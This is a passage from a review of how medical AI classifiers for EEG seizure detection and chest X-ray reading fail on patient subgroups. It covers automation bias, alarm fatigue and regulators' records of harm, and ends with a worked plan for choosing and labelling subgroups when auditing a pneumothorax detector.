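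False positives interrupt staff, so Saab and colleagues also counted how many occurred per 24 hours of EEG. They set the threshold to give a recall of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9, and counted a predicted onset as correct if it came within one minute of the real one or, in a more lenient version, within five. In all six combinations of recall and time window, the retrained network produced roughly half as many false positives as the original. These counts are averages over all recordings, so a children's ward would need a separate figure for children.

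### An adult-trained network on infants and children on life support

Barnouw's MIT master's thesis, from May 2026, concerns much sicker patients: children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine pumps and oxygenates the blood outside the body. Studies with continuous EEG monitoring have found seizures in an estimated 18% to 23% of these children.

SPaRCNet, a network trained on 50,697 ten-second EEG clips, mostly from adults, had matched or outperformed most experts at recognising seizures and similar patterns. Barnouw tested it unchanged on 209 recordings from 44 children on ECMO at a San Francisco hospital. The children's median age was about six months, and 17 of them had a seizure during EEG recording.

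For every ten seconds of EEG, SPaRCNet gives a probability for seizure, for each of four seizure-like patterns, and for "other". Barnouw combined these probabilities over time into a score for each patient, then looked for the cut-off that best separated the 17 children with seizures from the 27 without, as measured by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). J is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that flags patients equally often whether or not they have seizures.

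The best J was 0.27, at a cut-off that flagged 9 of the 17 children with seizures and 7 of the 27 without. The thesis's results table and discussion attribute this result to SPaRCNet's output for lateralised periodic discharges, a repetitive pattern on one side of the brain, though one figure caption attributes it to the seizure output. The best J for the seizure output was 0.07, at a cut-off that flagged all 17 children with seizures and 25 of the 27 without.

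Even the J of 0.27 may be luck, because there were so few patients. Nine out of 17 is a sensitivity of 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.31 to 0.74. Barnouw also chose the cut-off on the same children used to calculate J, which makes the result look better than it would on new patients. By a rough calculation, a score unrelated to seizures would reach a J of 0.27 at its best cut-off in about one in six cohorts of this size, and Barnouw tried three kinds of score with 11 internal thresholds each.

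SPaRCNet may have detected the seizures despite the poor result. The clinical labels recorded only whether a child had a seizure at any point, and a typical recording lasted almost 19 hours. A short seizure adds little to a total over that time, even if the network detects it perfectly. The experiment also had no adult comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of age from those of pump noise and sedation. Among the 44 children, age had almost no correlation with the seizure score. The thesis gives a hospital good reason not to assume that an adult detector will work on such patients, but it does not measure how many seizures the detector would miss.

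These methods can work on children's EEG. *Deep learning-based real-time seizure detection and multi-seizure classification on pediatric EEG* reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector developed on 199 patients, aged three months to 18 years, at a single children's hospital. The patients had come for routine diagnostic tests, and about half belonged to a normal comparison group, so this was a much easier task than monitoring infants on ECMO.

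### Sex and age in other EEG tasks

Researchers have compared men and women mostly in tasks other than seizure detection. An early example, now mainly of historical interest, is *Assessing gender fairness in EEG-based machine learning detection of Parkinson's disease* (Kurbatskaya, Jaramillo-Jimenez and colleagues, 2023), which pooled resting EEGs from 169 people at four centres in Colombia, Finland and the United States. Its classifier, a logistic regression on the strength of different frequency bands at 29 electrodes, was 80.5% accurate in men and 63.7% accurate in women.

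The model detected Parkinson's disease in 88.4% of the men who had it but only 46.1% of the women. It correctly classified 74.3% of the healthy men and 88.0% of the healthy women. A lower threshold for women might therefore have closed some of the gap in missed disease. The lower AUROC reported for women (0.67, compared with 0.81 for men) may not be evidence against this, because each AUROC equals the average of that group's sensitivity and specificity. Kurbatskaya and colleagues probably calculated the AUROCs from the model's yes-or-no answers, in which case they don't measure performance at other thresholds.

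The test set had only 32 men and 19 women. Two of the centres contributed three women each, and the model missed every woman with Parkinson's disease at both. Women made up 47% of the whole collection, so a shortage of women in the data is not an obvious explanation. Kurbatskaya and colleagues suggest that men's EEGs show more activity in some frontal and parietal channels, but none of these differences remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

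*Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection using EEG Data* (2025) compared three algorithms on three datasets and found that whether the classifiers favoured men or women depended on the dataset and the algorithm. Five standard methods for reducing bias did not remove the gaps.

Manjunath, Cheemakurthi and Sathyanarayana (July 2026), in *Deep Learning Approaches for Sleep Apnea Classification from Polysomnographic EEG Signals*, trained five models on 2,410 children to recognise disordered breathing from 30 seconds of EEG, and tested them on 575 others with the same mix of ages and sexes. The best AUROC was 0.750. All five models did better on girls than on boys, although the two groups were similar in age and had similar numbers of breathing events per hour. Performance was best at ages 8 and 10, and worse from 2 to 6 and from 13 to 18. The results by sex and age appear only in a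 chart, so the exact size of these gaps is unclear.

Manjunath and colleagues report results by sleep stage, and the differences are large. The best model's sensitivity fell from 0.87 when children were awake to 0.48 in deep sleep, while its specificity rose from 0.43 to 0.80. Another model, with nearly the same overall AUROC, found only 24% of the events in deep sleep. The researchers think the models mostly detect the brief arousal that often follows a blocked breath, which is less likely when a child is deeply asleep. A balanced mix of patients does not prevent this kind of gap, because the same child passes through both subgroups in one night.

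Some comparisons have found no gap. *Real-world evaluation of an automated EEG spike detection software* tested Persyst, a commercial spike detector. Its false positive rate was 39.4% in female patients and 41% in male patients, and it was almost identical in patients under and over 50. The rate was 37.6% when the EEG was otherwise normal and 46.4% when it was not. That difference is in the direction expected from the Stanford study, but it could be due to chance. These comparisons cover only false positives, so they don't show whether the program misses more spikes in one group than in another.

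*Improving diagnostic accuracy of routine EEG for epilepsy using deep learning* reports that a model for diagnosing epilepsy did better than chance in every subgroup except patients over 60 and those taking a single antiseizure drug. The test set had fewer than 120 people, so those two subgroups may just have been too small to show better-than-chance performance. The model's AUROC was 0.69 (confidence interval 0.56 to 0.80) for the 75 patients whose diagnosis was uncertain at the time of the EEG, the people for whom such a model would be most useful.

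### Patients who share a diagnosis

Patients with similar recorded traits can get very different results from the same detector. Viana, Duun-Henriksen and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world epilepsy monitoring with ultra-long-term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, followed ten adults with drug-resistant focal epilepsy for up to about 15 months, and some for longer, using a small two-channel EEG device under the scalp. The devices recorded 71,984 hours of EEG and 754 seizures.

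A detection program marked possible seizures so that experts had less to read. Its median sensitivity was 70.5% (interquartile range 48% to 94.6%), though the paper's discussion gives the median as 88.8%, which does not match its results. It made a median of 3.4 false detections a day (interquartile range 3 to 15.8). Performance was excellent in some patients and so poor in others that the experts had to review those patients' entire recordings. The program had done better in an earlier group of patients, with a sensitivity of 86% and 2.4 false detections a day.

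The high sensitivities may be somewhat overstated. Viana and colleagues searched a patient's whole recording only if the program had found fewer than 80% of the known seizures. For everyone else, they checked the program's detections, the hours around each seizure diary entry, and a random tenth of the recording. Patients had left 52% of the recorded seizures out of their diaries, so a seizure that the program missed could easily be missing from the diary too.

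Published averages hide this spread. *Real world testing and cost-effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL-ASE)*, the protocol for a trial of the same implant, reports that the implant's detection program had a mean sensitivity of 89% in nine people, with 5.5 false positives a day. The program could have missed half of the seizures in one or two of those people and still had that mean sensitivity.

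*Multiscale Cosine Convolution Neural Network for Robust and Interpretable Epileptic EEG Detection* reports an average of 0.95 false detections an hour on scalp EEG from 24 patients in CHB-MIT, a widely used public collection. Eleven patients had fewer than 0.1 an hour, but one had more than 10 and another more than 3. If the average gives each patient equal weight, those two account for over half of it. The paper suggests that the detector performed poorly on them because their seizures were very short and frequent. An evaluator could record which patients have such seizures and test them as a subgroup in a larger collection.

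### Foundation models for EEG

Developers now train foundation models on EEG as well, but Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, found almost no systematic evaluations of bias in such models. Subgroup testing is also rare for EEG classifiers in general. Rahmani and Sarwar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Biomarkers for Early Detection and Monitoring*, cite earlier work reporting that fewer than 5% of 62 EEG studies checked accuracy by age, sex or education.

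*Foundation Models for Epileptogenic Zone Identification in Drug-Resistant Epilepsy* is one of the few 2026 papers to break down a foundation model's results by sex and age. The model uses recordings from electrodes implanted in the brain to identify the tissue where seizures begin. The comparison covered ten patients in subgroups of one to five, which is too few to support conclusions, and the researchers declined to draw any.

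*NeuroAtlas* (Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark, tested ten EEG foundation models and other kinds of model on seven seizure collections with about 1,410 patients. Some of the collections cover distinct groups of patients. Each model received a score from 0 to 1, based on the share of seizures it found at false-alarm rates from 0.1 to 100 an hour. The best score was about 0.74 on SeizeIT1, a collection from Leuven, and about 0.50 on the Helsinki collection of newborns. Age is a plausible reason, because newborns' EEGs are very different from adults'. But the collections also differ in equipment, electrode layout and labelling, and the benchmark cannot separate these influences.

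Kontras and colleagues also looked at seizure types. The best EEG foundation model gave most focal seizures in two collections a score close to 1, but gave many in a third, Epilepsiae, much lower scores. A developer who had checked focal seizures only in the first two collections would have seen little reason for concern.

Age can also distort benchmarks. In TUAB, a standard collection of normal and abnormal EEGs, the two classes differ in age, so a model could score well partly by estimating how old the patient is. EEG power falls as frequency rises, and the steepness of that slope changes with age. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (2026) flattened the slope in the recordings and found that the classifiers' performance dropped. The researchers then paired abnormal and normal recordings from people of the same sex and within five years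 of the same age, and the results suggested that age was not the whole explanation. The slope seems to carry information about both age and disease, so a good score on TUAB does not establish how well a model recognises abnormal EEGs among patients of the same age.

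## How a subgroup failure harms patients

A classifier's error can injure a patient, depending on what staff do with the output and who else looks at the recording. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) describe how a flaw in the data or design leads to a wrong output, staff accept or question it, a decision changes, and the patient may be harmed. Staff have different chances to stop the error in each of the four uses below.

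### Sorting the reading queue

Some hospitals use classifiers to decide which scans radiologists read first. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a system that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert. Other scans get a grey marker and no priority.

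When the software misses a patient's clot, every flagged scan that arrives later moves ahead of that patient's scan, so the patient may wait longer than they would without the software. A false alarm makes other patients wait. The radiologist still reads every scan and can catch both errors, but perhaps too late for someone who is deteriorating. The average time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours after the system arrived, but this average does not show how long the missed cases waited.

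### Second reader beside a clinician

In this use, a clinician reads the image and also sees the model's output. If the model misses the disease, the clinician's own reading is the main safeguard. A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan, which costs money and exposes the patient to radiation.

Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, measured how much a correct alert helps. They asked 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye to read 20 chest X-rays, then showed them the same images with a commercial system's markings. Five of the X-rays showed a subtle pneumothorax. At first, the doctors answered "no pneumothorax" to these 339 times. After seeing the alert, they said they would order a CT in 211 of those cases (62%).

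These were survey answers, and the researchers used only images that the software had classified correctly. Still, most of those doctors would have had no reason to reconsider without an alert, which suggests that patients in a failing subgroup lose a prompt for their doctors to look again.

### Autonomous reporting of normal X-rays

Some software can issue a "normal" report without a radiologist seeing the image. One of Oxipit's products has European certification to do this. UK rules currently prohibit it because a human must sign the report, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026).

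An X-ray with a missed pneumothorax is then reported as normal. The clinician who requested it might doubt the report because of the patient's symptoms, but otherwise the error may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse. A false alarm does less harm because it sends the image to a radiologist, who would have read it anyway. Developers therefore set the threshold so that the classifier misses very little. Nash and colleagues cite sensitivities above 99%, with specificities of only 28% to 67%.

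The best argument for autonomous reporting is that radiologists also miss abnormalities. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites a study in which one autonomous reporting tool flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while the radiology reports identified 72.3%. But those figures combine all abnormalities and could hide a failing subgroup. The tool's regulatory clearance did not cover anteroposterior (AP) views, so many of the sickest patients were outside its intended use.

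Negative predictive value, the share of cleared images that are free of the disease, can be even less informative. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports a value of 99.7% for pneumothorax in a sample of 346 emergency chest X-rays. Only four patients had a pneumothorax, and the software missed one of them. A program that cleared every image would have scored 98.8%.

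Autonomous reporting also removes a way of discovering errors, because hospitals can no longer compare the output with a radiologist's report. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists re-read a random selection of the cleared images. The selection would need to be large. If one cleared image in 1,000 contained a missed pneumothorax, a random audit of 500 would have only about a 39% chance of including one.

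### Bedside seizure alarms

Emergency and intensive-care staff can now fit a simplified EEG headset in minutes. *From prehospital care to the emergency department* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews these devices and the programs that analyse their recordings. Many of the programs estimate seizure burden, the share of time a patient spends in seizure, and sound an alarm when it passes a set level. Their main purpose is to detect status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure or a run of seizures without recovery in between.

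If the program misses the seizures, staff may look for another cause of the patient's confusion or coma. Luo and colleagues consider this reasonable when the EEG shows no seizure activity, but they advise repeating or extending the recording if suspicion of seizures remains high. The delay matters because the first-line drugs work best within 5 to 10 minutes of seizure onset, and late treatment is associated with more deaths and neurological damage.

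A false alarm can lead staff to give unnecessary sedatives, which can suppress breathing and lower blood pressure, and some patients then need a ventilator. A neurologist who reads the EEG can catch both false alarms and missed seizures, but false alarms are more likely to be reviewed because an alarm prompts someone to call the neurologist.

### Why the failing subgroup often matters most

Classifiers tend to do best on obvious cases, which clinicians can often recognise without help or have already treated. For example, a chest drain can help a model detect a pneumothorax (air trapped in the chest), but a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed. If the model misses an untreated pneumothorax, the patient may be sent home or put on a ventilator with the air still in the chest. Cırıl and colleagues warn that the condition can then progress rapidly to a tension pneumothorax, in which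 pressure from the trapped air can cause the circulation to collapse.

Clinicians also find the subtle cases hard. Cırıl and colleagues cite a study of 563 emergency X-rays in which nearly half of the pneumothoraces that radiologists had flagged were missed by every non-radiology resident.

Among patients with seizures, those who are not convulsing most need an EEG, because doctors can see a convulsion and should treat it without waiting for software. Luo and colleagues report that studies found status epilepticus without convulsions in 8% to 48% of emergency patients who had an EEG for unexplained changes in consciousness. Seizures may also continue in the brain after treatment has stopped the convulsions. In these cases, a doctor who looks only at the patient cannot catch a classifier's error.

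### Do clinicians correct wrong output?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Most imaging experiments on it use mammograms or X-rays, so they are only indirect evidence about seizure alarms.

One of the most recent studies, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested a commercial product's real errors. It tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without the software and then, six weeks later, with it. The cases included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results, published in July 2026. For the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software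 to 39% with it, and their eyes paused on the images slightly less often.

On healthy cases that the software wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so false positives did not mislead them in the same way. One possible reason is that low scores reassured them, since the product displayed every region scoring at least 10 out of 100.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found that false negatives and false positives attributed to AI both misled radiologists. The radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. The researchers had invented the "AI" results, marking four cancers as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal.

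| Condition | Cancers missed, when marked normal | Healthy patients sent for CT, when marked abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result shown, kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result shown, then deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, suspicious areas boxed | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The analysis included only five radiologists, so the first column is based on 20 readings per condition. The radiologists always read without AI first and with boxes last, so practice could explain part of the improvement with boxes. But the rise in misses is large and consistent with the mammography result.

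Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced readers, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A classifier that fails on a subgroup could mislead staff in a similar way, because they learn to trust it on ordinary patients.

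In some studies, clinicians resisted wrong output. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on children with osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease). In 86 instances, at least five of the radiologists disagreed with the software. They were right in 76 of these, including 52 where the software had missed a fracture. This count excludes any errors that most of the radiologists accepted, so it does not give the share of the software's errors they caught.

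In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8%, against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms.

Evidence from routine practice is harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned when the software was right or become too willing to agree with it. They accepted 97% of its negative findings, but most of those were probably correct, so this figure does not show how many of the software's missed clots they caught.

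### Counting the missed cases

Suppose a vendor advertises a sensitivity of 0.90 for its model, and the model reads chest X-rays from 1,000 patients with an untreated pneumothorax. It would miss 100 of them at the advertised sensitivity, but 400 if its sensitivity for untreated cases is really 0.60. A sensitivity that low is realistic for some products, since Nakamura and colleagues measured 0.61 in patients lying on their backs.

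The table shows how many patients remain undiagnosed if clinicians catch the same share of the model's misses at both sensitivities.

| Share of the model's misses that clinicians catch | Undiagnosed at 0.90 | Undiagnosed at 0.60 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| 39% | 61 | 244 | 183 |
| Half | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| 71% | 29 | 116 | 87 |

If clinicians catch half of the extra misses, the number falls from 300 to 150. The mammography readers' results were 71% without the software and 39% with it. As an illustration only, the same drop here would leave another 128 patients undiagnosed at a sensitivity of 0.60.

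These patients as a group might still be better off with the software, because its alerts for the other 600 could reveal some cases clinicians would have overlooked. The table counts missed diagnoses rather than injuries, and some small pneumothoraces heal without treatment.

### False alarms and alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue means that staff respond less often or more slowly after many false alarms. Seizure alarms could easily cause it. Luo and colleagues describe an evaluation of Clarity, a commercial seizure-detection program, on 353 recordings. With the alarm set at a seizure burden of 10%, Clarity had 88% sensitivity and 60% specificity for status epilepticus. If 10 of every 100 monitored patients had the condition, staff would receive about 9 true alarms and 36 false ones.

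Luo and colleagues name alarm fatigue as a risk of low thresholds but give no measurements of how staff respond to seizure alarms over time. The direct evidence comes from studies of other software, cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as notifications repeated and doctors performing colonoscopies became less responsive to computer prompts.

Staff may also accept false alarms instead of ignoring them. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which five radiologists read X-rays from 1,200 patients, once unaided and once with each of four commercial tools. No tool improved overall accuracy, although four of the five radiologists felt more confident. For pleural effusions and lung nodules, some radiologists became less accurate with certain tools because they reported more false positives.

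Alarm fatigue could be worse among staff who care for particular subgroups of patients. Saab and colleagues' seizure detector raised more false alarms on clips with abnormalities that were not seizures, so staff caring for patients with such EEGs would see more false alarms than the hospital average. If they stopped responding to alarms, they could miss real seizures that the program had detected. This risk is plausible, but the studies above did not test it.

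### Has a subgroup failure harmed an actual patient?

There appears to be no published case in which investigators traced a patient's injury to a subgroup failure of an imaging or EEG classifier in use. The evidence for this comes mainly from reports to regulators and from recalls, so a case known only from a lawsuit or the news could have been missed.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 16% of 266 US safety reports about machine-learning devices described actual harm. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices had been recalled. The most common problems were with how people used the device, with its software and with its output, but a report of wrong output does not necessarily show whether one kind of patient was affected more than others.

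In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports in the FDA's adverse-event database. Most concerned two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. One of the other reports described a patient whose heart analysis was wrongly negative, and who later had serious chest pain and needed urgent cardiac catheterisation. The manufacturer blamed a human analyst's mistake, not the software.

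The absence of a traced case is weak evidence that no harm has occurred, because each report in the reporting system describes a single event and a subgroup failure is a pattern across many patients. Even at the advertised sensitivity of 0.90, a model misses one case in ten, so a single missed pneumothorax does not look like a malfunction. A hospital with ten untreated pneumothoraces a year would expect the model to miss one at that sensitivity and four at 0.60, but it would notice the difference only if someone reviewed all ten together.

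The reports also lack the information needed to find such a pattern. Babic and colleagues found that all 943 omitted the location of the event, and that the database did not show how often people had used each device. Without that number, nobody can calculate an error rate, either for a subgroup or for all patients. Some misses never reach the database because the patient never has a later EEG or CT scan that would reveal them.

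Outcome studies can miss the same harm. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that death rates among scanned patients were roughly unchanged after the lung-clot software was introduced, but these overall rates could hide worse outcomes in a small subgroup.

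## Choosing subgroups and labelling the test data

An evaluator auditing a model for subgroup gaps starts by writing a list of subgroups, before running the model on the test data. The evaluator then identifies which test images or recordings belong to each subgroup. Hospital records and image files already contain some of that information, and an expert has to add the rest by looking at the images or recordings themselves.

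### From intended use to a list

The list of subgroups depends on what the model is for. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that the FDA considers both a device's intended use, meaning its general purpose, and its indications for use, which name the disease and the patients. A seizure alarm for adults in intensive care needs subgroups for sedated patients and patients with brain injuries, while a program that reads routine EEGs in a children's clinic needs narrow age bands. If a hospital plans to run the model on patients outside the indications, those patients belong on the list too.

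| Head | Chest X-ray examples | EEG examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient traits | Age, sex, race, earlier lung disease | Age, sex, earlier brain injury |
| Disease subtype and severity | Size and position of a pneumothorax | Focal or generalised seizures, short or long seizures |
| Treatment already given | Chest drain | Sedatives, antiseizure drugs |
| Recording conditions | AP or PA view, portable machine, manufacturer, rotated patient | Number and layout of electrodes, manufacturer, electrical noise |
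| Care setting | Emergency department, intensive care, outpatient clinic | Intensive care, epilepsy ward, routine clinic |

Petrick and colleagues at the FDA describe the subgroup analyses in manufacturers' applications. The analyses cover patient demographics, the imaging device and protocol, and the type, size or shape of the disease. The examples do not include treatment the patient has already received, so a developer who worked only from them could overlook the chest drain.

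Patients without the disease also need to be divided into subgroups, so that the audit covers false alarms. For a pneumothorax detector, one such subgroup is patients whose drain is still in place after the lung has re-expanded. For a seizure detector, it could be clips without seizures that contain movement or slow waves.

### Ranking the list and fixing it

Few teams can label every subgroup, so the evaluator has to rank them by how much harm an error would do and how strong the reason is to expect a gap. *FUTURE-AI*, an international guideline for AI in healthcare (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), similarly recommends assessing any risk from such a tool by its likelihood and its effects.

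A clinician who treats these patients should judge the harm. Published failures can give reason to expect a gap, as can the conditions that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed (few cases, poor labels, subtle signs or a spurious cue). Untreated pneumothorax ranks high on both harm and reason to expect a gap. Worn joints have a wider AUROC gap but rank low on harm.

In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) set out the STANDING Together recommendations, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. They suggest identifying at-risk groups from the literature, the data, clinical experts and people with relevant lived experience, and warn that no single source is complete.

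The evaluator should settle the list of subgroups before seeing any results. If someone tests 40 subgroups that have no real gaps, each at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look significant by chance. A developer who has seen the results can also drop a subgroup with poor results, or move an age limit until the gap disappears. The dated plan therefore needs exact definitions, such as the age at which a patient counts as a child and the size below which a pneumothorax counts as small. Evaluators can still examine other subgroups later, as Alderman and colleagues recommend, but they should report those analyses as exploratory.

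### Schema completion

An expert can write a fuller list of subtypes in advance and then label each test case with them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion, where the schema is the dataset's set of possible labels. The training data don't need relabelling, which saves most of the work. In the experiment on MURA, a bone X-ray dataset, the test set had only about a twentieth as many cases as the training set.

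The radiologist who labelled the 643 hip fractures sorted them by how far the bone had shifted and by location. The four displacement groups include all 643, but the four location groups add up to only 598. The paper does not explain the other 45. A schema should have an "unclear" category for such cases, so that they do not drop out of the analysis unnoticed.

Labelling subgroups mainly takes expert time. One radiologist supplied these labels, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed about which fractures were subtle. A second expert could label a random sample to measure this. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also suggest that a professional body could agree on standard subtypes, which would make products easier to compare. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* similarly advises marking out the relevant subsets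 within a test dataset of tissue images.

Schema completion can find only the failures that the schema's author thought to look for. The chest-drain problem, for example, was discovered only because a radiologist reviewed the classifier's errors. Labelling every possible subtype is impossible in practice, and a new treatment that leaves a visible trace can make a good schema out of date.

### Labels that already exist

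Hospital records usually include age, sex and ward. In the CheXpertPlus test set that Bissoto and colleagues used, only 20 of 22,281 images were not labelled male or female. Race labels were less complete. Their table lists 16,217 images from White, Black and Asian patients, so the other 27% had another category or none.

Race categories also differ between countries, and in some places caste or tribe matters more to health. Alderman and colleagues recommend that patients report such traits themselves wherever possible. They also ask dataset creators to state how many entries are marked "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", because these can hide a group. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit in which a model used in planning end-of-life care had lower sensitivity for Hispanic patients whose recorded race was "Other". An evaluator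 using only the race column would have grouped these patients with everyone else marked "Other".

Sometimes too many entries are missing for any analysis. *Real-World Validation of PinPoint Blood Tests in the NHS*, a study of a cancer-risk model, could draw no conclusions about ethnicity because the data were missing for a large proportion of patients in most referral pathways. Alderman and colleagues note that data from underserved groups are more likely to be incomplete, so leaving out people with missing entries risks underrepresenting those groups. The results should include these people in a separate "Unknown" row.

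A patient's records may also list a chest drain that is not in the X-ray, because the X-ray was taken before the doctor inserted the drain or after its removal.

Image files in DICOM, the standard medical format, have a header that records technical settings. Joseph (2025), in *The Protocol Genome A Self-Supervised Learning Framework from DICOM Headers*, lists the manufacturer, machine model, protocol name and X-ray tube settings among the useful fields. Joseph's software has special codes for missing fields and splits free-text protocol names into words, so an evaluator should expect to handle both. The header may also give the view, but staff can enter it wrongly. Published error rates for these fields seem scarce, so it is worth checking the recorded view against the image in a sample of perhaps 100.

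**Radiology reports** may mention a drain, a portable machine or a small pneumothorax, and software can search thousands of them quickly. But radiologists leave out findings that seem unimportant, so a patient may have a drain that the report does not mention. A simple word search would also count "drain removed" as a drain.

Technicians' EEG notes, which Saab and colleagues used for training, can also supply subgroup labels. But technicians aren't required to record every movement, so a clip without a movement note may still contain movement, and a note typed slightly late can fall in the next clip. Experts should check these labels before anyone uses them to define a test subgroup.

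### Combinations of traits

Some gaps are widest between subgroups defined by two traits together. In the end-of-life audit, sensitivity was especially low for Hispanic men, and CheXzero had a wide gap between white men and Black women.

The number of cases falls quickly with each added trait. Bissoto and colleagues' test set has 1,164 images from Black patients. If these had the same mix of sexes and views as the whole set, about 477 would be of women, and about 63 of those would be PA views. Between 10% and 24% of images in the recorded subgroups showed cardiomegaly, so an estimate of sensitivity for Black women on PA views would be based on roughly 6 to 15 images with cardiomegaly. The true count will differ because these traits are not independent.

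*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* reports a similar problem for a model that does not use images. The researchers looked for patient subgroups, defined by up to three traits, on which the model did badly. They found 13, and the largest covered only 4.4% of the evaluation data.

The number of possible combinations also grows, from 28 pairs to 56 sets of three for eight yes-or-no traits. An evaluator should put a few combinations, chosen for clinical reasons, on the fixed list and leave the rest to exploratory analysis.

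### A plan for a pneumothorax detector

Suppose a hospital wants a pneumothorax detector to move suspicious X-rays of adults up the reading queue. The images come from the emergency department and intensive care. The hospital has 3,000 test X-rays, 300 of them with a pneumothorax. All its X-ray machines are the same make, so manufacturer is not on its list. The harm and evidence ratings below are judgements, and another team might reasonably order the lower rows differently.

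| Rank | Subgroup | Harm from a miss | Reason to expect a gap | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No chest drain | High: possibly nobody knows about the pneumothorax | Strong: several models did worse without drains | New label |
| 2 | Small pneumothorax and no drain | Medium: some heal untreated, others grow | Strong: foundation models missed about half | New label |
| 3 | Portable AP view | High: these patients are often very ill | Moderate: gaps by view for other findings | Image file, with a sample checked |
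| 4 | Emergency patient with no known lung disease | High: the patient may go home | Moderate: more misses in low-risk patients | Hospital records |
| 5 | Rotated patient | Average | Moderate: one product found only 7 of 15 cases | New label |
| 6 | Aged 18 to 40, or over 80 | Average | Moderate: wide age gaps for many findings | Hospital records |
| 7 | Race, including "unknown" | Average | Mixed evidence | Hospital records |
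| 8 | Sex | Average | Mixed evidence | Hospital records |

Three of the eight subgroups need new labels. A radiologist can look at each pneumothorax image once and record whether there is a drain, how large the pneumothorax is, and whether the patient is rotated. At one minute an image, 300 images would take five hours. The radiologist should not see the model's scores, because knowing that the model missed a pneumothorax could lead the radiologist to judge it as smaller.

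These labels are enough to calculate sensitivity. To compare false alarms, the hospital also needs to know which of the 2,700 other images show a drain or a rotated patient. Labelling all of them at the same pace would take another 45 hours, but labelling a random 300 would take five. A random sample may contain few drains, so the hospital could use its records to find more.

If a fifth of the pneumothorax images have no drain, as in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set, the top subgroup has 60 images. If half of those show a small pneumothorax, the second subgroup has 30, and splitting it by sex would leave about 15 men and 15 women. The hospital might need to collect more untreated cases to measure sensitivity precisely enough. Petrick and colleagues accept that a test set may need extra cases from rare subgroups. The overall sensitivity would then no longer reflect the hospital's usual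 mix of patients, so the evaluator would have to reweight it or report only the subgroup figures.

### What the guidelines ask for

In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) give a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, including diagnostic ones. They ask researchers to report performance with confidence intervals "for any key subgroups", describe treatments received, and state how much data was missing and how it was handled. Their only example of a key subgroup is sociodemographic. A pneumothorax study could therefore report results by age and sex and mention that many patients had drains, but never report results separately for patients with and without drains. Collins and colleagues say the checklist is not a tool for judging quality.

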